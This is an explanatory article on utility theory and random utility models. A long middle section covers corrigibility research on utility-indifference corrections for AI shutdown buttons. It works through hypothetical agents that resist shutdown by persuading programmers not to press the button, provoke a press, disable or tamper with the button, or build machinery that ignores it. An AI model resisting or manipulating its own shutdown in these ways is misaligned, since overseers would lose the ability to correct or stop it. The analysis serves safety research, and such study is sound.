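# Random utility models and approximate representation theorems for noisy, nearly coherent preferences

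## Preferences, utility functions and choices that vary

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a piece of software) chooses among options, and what makes its choices coherent. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. The classical theorems provide a utility function only for an agent whose preferences are perfectly consistent, and neither people nor language models meet that standard. Two approaches start from the classical theory but allow for inconsistency. A random utility model treats the inconsistency as chance variation in what the agent wants, while an approximate representation theorem bounds how far the agent's preferences can be from consistent ones.

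### Preferences and rankings

A preference relation on a set of options records whether the agent finds the first option in each pair at least as good as the second. If a is at least as good as b but b is not at least as good as a, the agent strictly prefers a to b. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them.

Such a record is a ranking if it meets two conditions. Completeness requires that for any a and b, either a is at least as good as b or b is at least as good as a. Transitivity requires that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. Whether completeness is reasonable depends on what we mean by a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), completeness holds automatically if preferences are only dispositions to choose, since an agent that has to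 pick will pick something. If preferences are judgements about which option is better, an agent may have no judgement about some pairs.

An agent that strictly prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a cannot have a utility function. The function would need u(a) > u(b), u(b) > u(c) and u(c) > u(a), which together imply the contradiction u(a) > u(a). Such an agent is also open to exploitation. If it holds a, it will pay a small fee to swap a for c, another to swap c for b, and a third to swap b for a, leaving it with its original option and three fees poorer. Philosophers call this the money pump, and it is the standard argument that preferences ought to be transitive.

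Conversely, if preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, some utility function represents them. This function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its values carries information. The values 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, −5 describe an agent that ranks a over b over c equally well.

Ordinal utilities therefore cannot be meaningfully averaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one coin flip yields an option with utility 2 or 4, and another yields an option with utility 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order, so the new numbers are just as correct, but the averages are now 3 and 5 and the second flip looks better.

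### How a lottery fixes the size of a utility

Assigning utilities whose sizes are meaningful requires asking the agent about risk. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Suppose an agent likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and must choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. The agent takes the lottery at p = 1 and Bangkok at p = 0. It is indifferent at some value in between, which is 3/4 in the encyclopedia's example.

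Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If the agent values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, then

u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. The step from Bangkok to Cardiff is 1/4 on the first scale and 1 on the second, so the size of a difference depends on the unit. But ratios of differences stay the same. On both scales, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok. A scale that is fixed except for its zero and its unit is called an interval scale. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is a familiar example.

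The value 3/4 is only as precise as the indifference point it comes from. If the agent's answers show only that it switches between p = 0.70 and p = 0.80, then Bangkok's utility lies somewhere in that range, and the ratio just computed could be anything from 0.25 to about 0.43.

The example assumed that the agent values lotteries by averaging. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what conditions its preferences must satisfy for that assumption to hold. Their theorem has four axioms about preferences over lotteries. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third is continuity, which means there is always a switching point. If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth is independence. If lottery p is at least as good as lottery q, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves that ranking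 unchanged.

The theorem: given finitely many outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and preferences over all lotteries on them, the preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility,

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. The function is unique up to its zero and its unit. Any other function that works has the form αu + β, with α positive.

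The proof follows the holiday example. The worst outcome is assigned utility 0 and the best 1. By continuity, every other outcome has a switching probability, which becomes its utility. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing each outcome in a lottery with the best-or-worst gamble that matches it. These replacements reduce every lottery to a single gamble between best and worst, in which the chance of the best equals the sum above. The agent prefers the lottery with the greater chance of the best outcome.

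Independence is the main reason that the utility of a lottery must be an expected value, and it is also the axiom that people most famously violate. In a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2–34 pay $2,500 and tickets 35–100 pay $2,400. When tickets 35–100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. No expected utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0) and the second requires it to be smaller.

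Language models also violate the axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models with questions based on all four axioms and scored each model by the proportion of its decisions that complied. Models that reason before answering scored consistently higher than models that answer at once. That is encouraging, but the theorem's "if and only if" concerns preferences that satisfy the axioms everywhere, so it implies nothing about preferences that satisfy them in most instances.

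### Choices that vary

There is a more basic mismatch. Offer an agent the same two options 100 times, and suppose that it picks a 73 times and b 27 times. Write P(a,b) for the choice probability, the probability that the agent picks a when offered a and b; here P(a,b) is about 0.73. (It is an estimate. With 100 independent trials the sampling error is roughly nine points either way.)

Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, cites a finding that as many as 30% of people may choose differently when they face the same pair of lotteries a second time. Ryan considers this rate too high to be explained by indifference.

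The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not cover such an agent, because it starts from a preference relation, in which "a is at least as good as b" either holds or does not. This agent's choices do not define such a relation, since 73 of them indicate one strict preference and 27 indicate the opposite.

One can define a preference relation by majority, counting a as at least as good as b whenever P(a,b) is at least 1/2. Ryan calls this weak stochastic preference. It is complete because P(a,b) and P(b,a) add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. But it discards the size of the majority, so an agent that picks a over b 51 times in 100 gets the same relation as one that picks a 99 times. The relation also need not be transitive.

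### Three strengths of stochastic transitivity

Stochastic transitivity extends transitivity from preferences to choice probabilities. Suppose P(a,b) is still 0.73 and a third option c has P(b,c) = 0.60, so the agent favours a over b and b over c. The three strengths of stochastic transitivity set different minimums for how often the agent should pick a over c.

| Form | Condition on P(a,c), when P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2 | In the example |
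|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 1/2 | At least 0.50 |
| Moderate | Above the smaller of the two (or all three equal) | Above 0.60 |
| Strong | At least the larger of the two, and above it if both exceed 1/2 | Above 0.73 |

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses these definitions. Authors differ on borderline cases. Ryan's strong form, for instance, would accept exactly 0.73, though no finite set of data could detect such a small difference.

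Weak transitivity is ordinary transitivity of the majority relation, and an agent that violates it has a cycle. It barely constrains the sizes of the probabilities. If P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both 0.95, weak transitivity still allows P(a,c) to be 0.51, though such an agent would be very odd. Moderate transitivity excludes that case, and it excludes a much larger share of cases as options are added. He and Natenzon count the orderings of the choice probabilities by size that satisfy each condition. With three options, moderate transitivity keeps two thirds of the orderings that weak transitivity allows, and with five it keeps fewer than one in seventeen.

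Strong transitivity is a natural condition if each option has one position on a single utility scale and only the two options' positions affect the odds of choosing one over the other. When b lies between a and c, a and c are further apart than either is from b, so the choice between a and c should be the most lopsided of the three. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, states that when one observes every pair, strong transitivity holds if and only if a model of this kind fits the choice probabilities.

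Real choices often violate strong transitivity. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. Under strong transitivity, they should have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks more than 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. This satisfies weak transitivity and narrowly satisfies moderate transitivity.

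An old story, which He and Natenzon retell, suggests one reason. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper then brings out an identical bicycle with a bell. The child immediately picks it over the plain bicycle, but still cannot decide between it and the pony. If P(bicycle, pony) = 0.5 and P(bicycle with bell, bicycle) = 1, strong transitivity requires P(bicycle with bell, pony) = 1, so the child would always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony. Moderate transitivity requires only that this probability be above 0.5, which seems more reasonable for such a small improvement.

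The psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo found the same pattern in the 1960s with a task that has a correct answer. They showed people pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. People picked the larger one 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape and 67% of the time when it had a different shape. The difference in area was the same in both pairs, so the 18-point gap must come from how hard the shapes are to compare. This is a problem for inferring the size of a utility difference from a choice frequency, because the same difference can produce different frequencies.

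### Three ways to describe an imperfect chooser

Economists and psychologists have three main ways of modeling an agent like the one that picks a over b 73 times in 100. One is the random utility model, which supposes that the agent draws a ranking at random each time and chooses the highest-ranked option. In this case, a ranks above b in 73% of the draws. Each ranking is transitive, and all the variation comes from the draw. The same mathematics describes a population of people with fixed but different tastes. For example, Si reproduces the three snack percentages exactly with four such types of people.

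The second approach keeps one utility function and adds noise. In a Fechnerian model, named after the psychologist Gustav Fechner, P(a,b) depends only on the utility difference u(a) − u(b) and never falls as that difference grows. The 73% then reflects a fixed preference for a that the agent sometimes fails to act on.

The third approach, approximate representation, starts from a preference relation that breaks one of the classical axioms and measures by how much. For choices among lotteries, *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) proves that if a preference satisfies an approximate version of independence, then some expected utility function is close to a utility function that represents the preference. The approach has no random element, so if an agent's choices vary from one trial to the next, they must be turned into a preference relation, by majority or in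 some other way, before a theorem of this type applies.

How precise the resulting utilities need to be depends on their use. The "utility indifference" proposal for safe shutdown is a demanding case. Designers add a correction to an agent's utility whenever someone presses its shutdown button. The correction equals the difference between two expected utilities, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. If the correction is too large, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, and if it is too small, the agent has a reason to prevent the press.

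## What an indifference correction requires of a utility function

The best-known version of the correction comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper that introduced the word "corrigible" for an AI system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. Its main example is an agent with a shutdown button. Almost any goal gives such an agent a reason to stop people from pressing the button, because it can't pursue that goal once it is off.

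### The shutdown model

In the model, the agent first chooses an action, a, from a finite set. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which before taking a second action. The first action may change the probability of a press, written p(press; a). For example, the agent might talk the programmers out of pressing the button or provoke them into pressing it.

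The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want. It may contain mistakes, so the programmers include a shutdown button. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards the agent for shutting down. The problem is to combine the two into a single function U under which the agent shuts down after a press, does nothing to prevent or cause a press, makes sure that any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise maximizes U_N.

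The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to use U_N if there is no press and U_S if there is one. Suppose U_S assigns utility c to shutting down and less to anything else. Taken alone, U_S describes the same preferences whatever the size of c. But an agent with both functions can compare c with the utility it would get by carrying on, so the size of c affects its preferences.

Some illustrative numbers show how. Say the agent expects a U_N of 10 if it does its job normally and nobody presses the button, and the probability of a press is 0.5. By putting some effort into persuading the programmers, at a cost of 0.1 in U_N, it can cut that probability to 0.1. Its expected utilities are

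normal work: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c

persuasion: 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1c.

Persuasion is better whenever c is below 9.775. Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues is the general form of this result. For any action that costs something in U_N and makes a press less likely, there is a threshold ζ such that the agent prefers that action to normal work whenever the shutdown payoff is below ζ. They give the threshold as

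ζ = v_N(a⁻) − p(no press; a*) × χ / δ.

Here a* is normal work, a⁻ is the manipulative action, v_N is the value of an action if no press follows, χ is the cost of manipulating, and δ is the resulting fall in the probability of a press. In the example, ζ = 9.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 9.775.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. If the shutdown payoff is too high, the agent will give up utility to bring about a press. Suppose that giving up the same 0.1 could raise the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent then provokes the programmers whenever c is above 10.025. This could be the more dangerous failure, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

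In this example, then, c has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues set it to the highest U_N the agent can get without a press, which is 10 here. They add in a footnote that nearby values may be good enough if the agent loses a lot of utility by manipulating, and that c has to be closer to this value when the loss is smaller. In the example, halving the loss to 0.05 narrows the width of the safe range from 0.25 to 0.125.

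Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a similar problem in which an agent runs a car factory that can build petrol or electric cars. The public decides that petrol cars are a mistake and presses a button. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is worth 1 throughout. The agent can give up one petrol car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these values, it lobbies to delay the press.

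Holtman then tried values from 0.5 to 3.5, in steps of 0.5, for an electric car built after the press. The agent lobbied to delay the press at values below 2 and to hasten it at values above 2. It did not lobby at 2, where an electric car built after the press is worth exactly as much as a petrol car built before it. The steps are too coarse to show how wide the safe range is.

### The correction

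Even a perfectly chosen payoff goes out of date. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery. It can now achieve much more by the standard of U_N, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. After a heavy loss, it would have a reason to seek shutdown. They therefore replace the fixed payoff with a correction f(a) that depends on the first action:

U = U_N if there is no press

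U = U_S + f(a) if there is a press

f(a) = E[U_N given no press; a] − E[U_S given press; a].

E is the expected value, which the agent computes with its own probabilities after taking action a. The first term adds the value the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. If shutdown is worth 3 under U_S, the correction is 10 − 3 = 7 for normal work and 9.9 − 3 = 6.9 for persuasion.

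The correction does not interfere with the shutdown. The first action is over by the time of the press, so f(a) adds the same amount to the utility of every second action. The best second action is therefore still the one that is best by U_S.

Theorem 4 is the main result. Write v_N(a) for E[U_N given no press; a]. If there is no press, the agent expects v_N(a). If there is a press, it expects

E[U_S given press; a] + f(a) = v_N(a).

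The two are equal, so the action is worth v_N(a) whatever the probability of a press. In the example, normal work is therefore worth 10 and persuasion 9.9. In effect, the agent plans as if no press will happen, and it will not accept any loss in U_N, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (2010) by Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote *Corrigibility*. In Armstrong's scenario, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A capable AI would deal with the detonator first. But if it did not care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to do so, and the person could still stop it.

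Armstrong starts from the AI's utility function, u, and an event X, such as the detonation. Consider all the possible worlds that share one history up to the moment when X either happens or does not. Call those in which it happens E₁ and the rest E₀, and write U(E₁) and U(E₀) for the AI's expected utility in each group. The new utility function is

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X happens

v = u if it does not.

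The expected value of v is then U(E₀) in both groups. The correction is the same difference of two expected utilities, calculated separately for each history. One advantage of the method is that designers do not have to understand u, as long as they can access and change it. But this assumes the AI has a utility function to change, which is in doubt for an agent whose preferences are only partly coherent.

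The same device works for changes of task. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. The robot gains a point for each such drink and loses one if a human ID check finds that it made a mistake at the door. Only 1% of guests face a check, so the robot gives everyone a wristband. This earns it 0.99 points per guest on average, compared with about 0.50 for judging age by appearance. A corrective reward between the two jobs cancels the robot's gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so it goes back to judging by appearance.

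### How exact the correction has to be

Soares and colleagues assume an exact correction. What an inexact one would do follows from their model in a few lines, although they do not work it out themselves. Suppose that the agent receives f(a) + e(a) after a press, where e(a) is the correction error. With no press it still expects v_N(a). With a press it now expects v_N(a) + e(a). Weighting these by their probabilities gives

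value of a = v_N(a) + p(press; a) × e(a).

Take the simplest case, in which the error is the same number e for every action. A negative e tempts the agent to prevent a press, and a positive e tempts it to cause one. The most it will pay to do so is

|e| × (change in the probability of a press).

In the running example, manipulation carries a utility penalty of 0.1 and moves the probability of a press by 0.4, from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9. It therefore increases expected utility on net once the error in the direction that favors manipulation is larger than 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

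| Error e | Normal work (press probability 0.5) | Prevent press (0.1) | Cause press (0.9) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 9.75 | 9.85 | 9.45 | Prevent |
| −0.25 | 9.875 | 9.875 | 9.675 | Tie |
| −0.10 | 9.95 | 9.89 | 9.81 | Normal work |
| 0 | 10 | 9.90 | 9.90 | Normal work |
| +0.10 | 10.05 | 9.91 | 9.99 | Normal work |
| +0.25 | 10.125 | 9.925 | 10.125 | Tie |
| +0.50 | 10.25 | 9.95 | 10.35 | Cause |

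The tolerance is 0.25 in either direction. With a fixed payoff, it was 0.225 below 10 and 0.025 above. The tolerances differ because manipulation reduces the corrected agent's utility whether or not a press follows, but reduces the utility of an agent with a fixed payoff only if there is no press.

Errors that vary between actions are worse. Suppose each action's error can be as large as ε in either direction. When manipulation means preventing a press, the worst case is a correction that is too small by ε for normal work and too large by ε for the manipulative action. This raises the value of manipulation relative to normal work by 0.5ε + 0.1ε = 0.6ε, so the agent can prefer manipulation once ε is above about 0.17. Uneven errors can also distort choices unrelated to the button. If two actions both carry a press probability of 0.5 and the correction is too large by 0.3 for one of them, that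 action's value is overstated by 0.15.

The tolerance depends heavily on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating, which is consistent with the footnote in *Corrigibility*. Reducing that loss from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the tolerance for a constant error from 0.25 to 0.025. If the agent loses no utility by manipulating, the tolerance is zero.

Even rounding errors in a computer can then affect a choice. Holtman notes that floating-point inaccuracies shifted the button press by one time step in a few simulation traces from the first version of the paper. Errors this small can change only a choice between options that are tied or nearly tied, but an exact correction creates such ties wherever manipulation does not itself reduce utility.

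Another of Holtman's simulations shows that a small incentive can defeat a correction. This time the agent had a correction and could press the button or disable it, either of which slightly changed that step's car production. The agent left the button alone when tampering lowered production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when tampering raised production by 1%. Holtman recommends making the agent lose more utility if it tampers. For example, the agent could treat the absence of a regular, cryptographically signed message from its operators as a button press, so it would have to steal or crack the key to disable the button. By the formula above, a greater loss from tampering also allows a larger error in the correction.

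*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for the case in which the agent gives up nothing by tampering with the shutdown button. The theorem assumes several conditions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about what happens after any tampering, not about the tampering itself. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause it. The result holds however small the preference is.

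Thorstad objects that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would mind tampering with the button after they had asked it to shut down. This seems right. In the terms used here, such an agent has a high cost of manipulation, so it can tolerate a larger error. But the designers would have to know that the agent cares about this, and how much.

A more recent scheme, from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), bases the agent's reward on its own predictions of reward, with a small bonus for accepting changes to its goal. The scheme does not strictly discourage tampering that does not reduce the agent's reward, so Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the channel for goal changes reduces it at least slightly.

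A small error can be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent with an exactly balanced correction would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction from its own code. They suggest leaving a slight imbalance so that deleting it would make the agent worse off, and they think the agent would probably still behave as intended. This is consistent with the table as long as the imbalance is small compared with the utility the agent would give up to manipulate.

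### What the formula takes for granted

The two utilities have to be on one scale. Suppose that one set of lottery questions, about normal operation, places the agent's prospects 0.8 of the way from the worst outcome in that set to the best. A second set, about shutdown, gives 0.6. The difference of 0.2 is meaningless, because each set has its own zero and unit. Putting both utilities on one scale also requires questions about lotteries that mix outcomes from the two sets. A single interval scale for all the outcomes is enough, since a change of unit multiplies the correction, the error and the disutility of manipulation by the same factor.

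This requirement is easy to miss in the original model, where the programmers write U_S and the agent uses the same U_S to calculate f(a). The programmers can choose any scale for U_S because the correction subtracts whatever U_S is expected to add. The difficulty appears when someone has to estimate both utilities from an agent's behavior. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids the balancing by putting several utility functions in strict order of priority, with the ordinary task last, so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a safety function.

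Both terms of the correction are expected utilities, so the formula also assumes that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. One could still compute the correction for an agent that makes the choices in Allais's paradox, but it might not make the agent indifferent.

The probabilities in those averages must be the agent's own. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the correction should use the agent's model of the world even when that model is wrong. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) shows why this can work for an agent that is still learning. In its design, people can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal. Whenever they do, a balancing term makes up the difference between the agent's expected reward under the old function and under the new one. The agent calculates both expectations from the same learned model, so from the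 moment the agent is switched on, it is indifferent to who controls the terminal, however poor its predictions are.

So the correction error measures how far the correction departs from the agent's own valuations. The correction can be exact even when the agent is quite wrong about the world. Designers who misjudge what the agent wants will get the correction wrong, even if they know the world perfectly. When the agent's choices are noisy, its wants are harder to find out than the facts about the world.

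The agent also needs a value for every first action. Soares and colleagues note that in a setting with many steps, the agent needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history of actions and observations. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are already a million histories after three steps. Armstrong shows that fewer corrections are needed, because one correction can cover a group of histories until the agent can tell them apart. An agent that evaluates expected utilities for itself can also work out each correction only when it needs it. But people who estimate the utilities from outside would have to do so for situations the agent has never faced.

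For some actions the value may not exist. If the agent is certain that a press will follow action a, then "E[U_N given no press; a]" is conditioned on an event with probability zero, and calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong saw this problem in 2010 and recommended tying the correction to an event that the AI cannot predict, such as a quantum measurement. Holtman encountered it in the car factory, where the agent often knows exactly when the press will come. When the simulator replaced the undefined values with zero, the agent went back to lobbying.

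Finally, the error has to be small compared with the utility the agent gives up in order to manipulate. In the holiday example, the agent's answers might place Bangkok between 0.70 and 0.80 of the way from the worst holiday to the best. If an agent's worst and best outcomes are 10 units apart, the same range allows an error of up to half a unit on either side of the midpoint, which is twice the tolerance in the table.

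### Two faults of an exact correction

Precision is necessary for this method but not sufficient. Soares and colleagues found two faults that remain even when the correction is exactly right.

The agent has no incentive to preserve its own ability to shut down. Imagine that it is writing software to control heavy machinery, and that making the machines obey the button would cost 0.1 in U_N. If they do not obey, they will keep running after a press, which U_S rates at −1,000 instead of 3. The correction makes up for this:

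| | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.9 | 3 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore it | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

Theorem 6 states that the agent will let the machines ignore the button, however small the saving in U_N and however bad the result is as measured by U_S.

Holtman tried two remedies in a version of the factory where the agent could build a second assembly line under the control of another agent. The first scaled the correction down to 90% of its proper size. The agent then chose a line that it could stop, but it also started lobbying again to delay the press, as expected when the correction is too small. The second added a large penalty for ending up in a position where shutdown would go badly. This also led the agent to choose a line it could stop, without the lobbying. However, Holtman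 says the penalty would not stop the agent from building an unstoppable line that made only petrol engines, because U_S counts only finished cars.

The second fault is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose that U_N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N given no press; a] is 10, and by Theorem 4 the agent values building the arm at 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

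Holtman reproduced this fault in the factory with a gamble that either doubled one step's production or reduced it to zero, and an arm that pressed the button after a loss. Under the correction from *Corrigibility*, the agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's own version calculates the correction from the state of the world when the button is pressed, rather than from the action before it. With that change, the agent refused the gamble at odds worse than even and took it at better odds, indifferent to the fact that losing would press the button.

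## Random utility: choosing by a randomly drawn ranking

An indifference correction requires a utility function, but an agent that picks a over b 73 times in 100 may not have one. The random utility model, which Block and Marschak set out in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959), describes such an agent with a set of rankings instead.

### A distribution over rankings

Take a finite set of options, and call any selection of them that someone might offer the agent a menu. The model consists of a probability for each strict ranking of all the options. Faced with a menu D, the agent draws a ranking according to these probabilities and takes whichever option in D stands highest in it. Therefore

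P(x from D) = the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else in D.

For a menu of two options, this is the familiar P(a,b).

Despite its name, the model needs only rankings. The agent could draw a utility function instead, but Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, shows that the two versions produce the same choice probabilities. To convert from utility functions to rankings, we give each ranking the total probability of the utility functions that order the options that way. For options a, b and c, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, −5 give the same ranking, so the data can show how often the agent ranks a above b, but not how far above.

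### What the model rules out

The model's simplest prediction, called regularity, is that adding options to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option that was already on it. Suppose x is on the menu D, and E is D with some additions. Any ranking that puts x first among the options in E also puts it first among those in D, so P(x from D) is at least as large as P(x from E). Shoppers sometimes violate regularity. In the decoy effect, a shop sells more of a product after putting a clearly worse version next to it.

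Here are some choice probabilities that satisfy regularity:

| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c} | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| {a,b} | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| {a,c} | 0.60 | | 0.40 |
| {b,c} | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When c leaves the full menu, the probability of a rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Under the model, the extra 0.10 can come only from draws that put c first and a second, because those are the draws in which the agent switches from c to a. So the ranking cab has probability 0.10. Similar subtractions give the other five:

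| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| abc | b gains when a leaves: 0.60 − 0.30 | 0.30 |
| acb | c gains when a leaves: 0.40 − 0.30 | 0.10 |
| bac | a gains when b leaves: 0.60 − 0.40 | 0.20 |
| bca | c gains when b leaves: 0.40 − 0.30 | 0.10 |
| cab | a gains when c leaves: 0.50 − 0.40 | 0.10 |
| cba | b gains when c leaves: 0.50 − 0.30 | 0.20 |

These subtractions are examples of Block–Marschak polynomials. The general formula for an option x on a menu D is

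K(x, D) = Σ (−1)ᵏ P(x from E),

where the sum runs over every menu E that contains D, and k is the number of options that E adds to D. In other words, start with P(x from D), subtract the probabilities for the menus with one extra option, add back those for the menus with two extra options, and so on. If the data come from a random utility model, the result is the probability of drawing a ranking in which everything outside D is above x and everything else in D is below it.

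No menu is larger than {a,b,c}, so the polynomials for that menu are just the choice probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. They are the chances that a, b and c rank first. For the menu that contains only a,

K(a, {a}) = 1 − 0.50 − 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.30,

which is the chance that a ranks last. This matches the table, where bca and cba have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20. The corresponding values for b and c are 0.20 and 0.50.

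A probability cannot be negative, so if any polynomial is negative, no distribution over rankings fits the data. In 1978, the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if no polynomial is negative, some distribution over rankings fits the data exactly. The economists Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik proved the same theorem in 1986 without knowing of Falmagne's result, according to Saito.

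With three options, Falmagne's condition is no stronger than regularity. With four, it is. Suppose that the agent picks a over b half the time. Adding c to the menu lowers the probability of a to 0.40, adding d instead also lowers it to 0.40, and adding both lowers it to 0.20. Every addition lowers the probability, as regularity requires, and one can fill in the other menus so that regularity holds throughout. But

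K(a, {a,b}) = 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.20 = −0.10.

In 0.10 of all draws, a beats b but loses to c, and in 0.10, a beats b but loses to d. Adding both c and d can therefore lower the probability of choosing a by at most 0.20, but here it falls by 0.30.

*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) uses a network from Samuel Fiorini's short proof of Falmagne's theorem. The network has one node for every set of options. Each ranking is a path that starts at the full set and removes the best option, then the second best, until none are left. Each polynomial is the probability that flows along one step, and inflow equals outflow at every node except the first and last. If no flow is negative, one can divide the flow among rankings. To do this, one picks the step with the smallest positive flow and finds a path of positive flow that includes it. One then assigns that amount of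 probability to the path's ranking, subtracts it from every step on the path, and repeats until no flow is left.

### Testing the model without every menu

Falmagne's condition requires data on every menu. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, and an experimenter may have tested only the 45 pairs. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found an equivalent condition, the axiom of revealed stochastic preference, that applies to whichever menus were tested. For any list of possible choices from those menus, with repeats allowed, the sum of their probabilities must not exceed the largest number of listed choices that agree with a single ranking. Random utility implies this because the sum equals the average number of listed choices that agree with a randomly drawn ranking, and an average cannot exceed the maximum.

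Take the list "a over b, b over c, c over a". No ranking can make more than two of these choices, so

P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) ≤ 2.

This condition, called the triangle inequality, rules out the odd agent with P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.95 and P(a,c) = 0.51. For that agent, P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) = 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.49 = 2.39, which exceeds the limit of 2. To fit a random utility model, its P(a,c) would have to be at least 0.90.

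For pairwise data on up to five options, the triangle inequalities are the only conditions to test (Stoye 2019, *Revealed Stochastic Preference*). With more options, the test becomes much harder. The axiom consists of infinitely many inequalities because the lists can be of any length (Turansick 2023, *On Graphical Methods in Stochastic Choice*). Stoye explains that a finite number of them would be enough, but that finding them generally takes too much computation. For pairwise data, a complete set with no redundant conditions is known only for fewer than eight options (Kono, Saito and Sandroni 2024, *Axiomatization of random utility models with missing data*).

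The model can also help fill in missing data. Kono and colleagues used an experiment in which 141 people chose from every menu that could be formed from five lotteries, six times per menu. After adjusting the choice frequencies to fit a random utility model, they hid the frequencies for two of the lotteries and calculated the range of values the model allowed. The ranges were much narrower than those obtained by requiring only that probabilities add up to 1, especially for large menus.

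### Cycles within the model

The triangle inequality leaves room for cycles. Suppose that an agent draws the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with a probability of one third each:

| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | yes | yes | no |
| BCA | no | yes | yes |
| CAB | yes | no | yes |
| Choice probability | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The three probabilities add up to exactly 2, so this is a valid random utility model. But the agent usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in majority voting in the eighteenth century. A majority of three voters with these rankings would choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

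So neither condition implies the other. The agent with the 0.95s passes weak transitivity but fails the random utility test, and Condorcet's agent does the reverse. Si notes more generally that random utility models and models based on a single utility scale overlap, but neither class contains the other.

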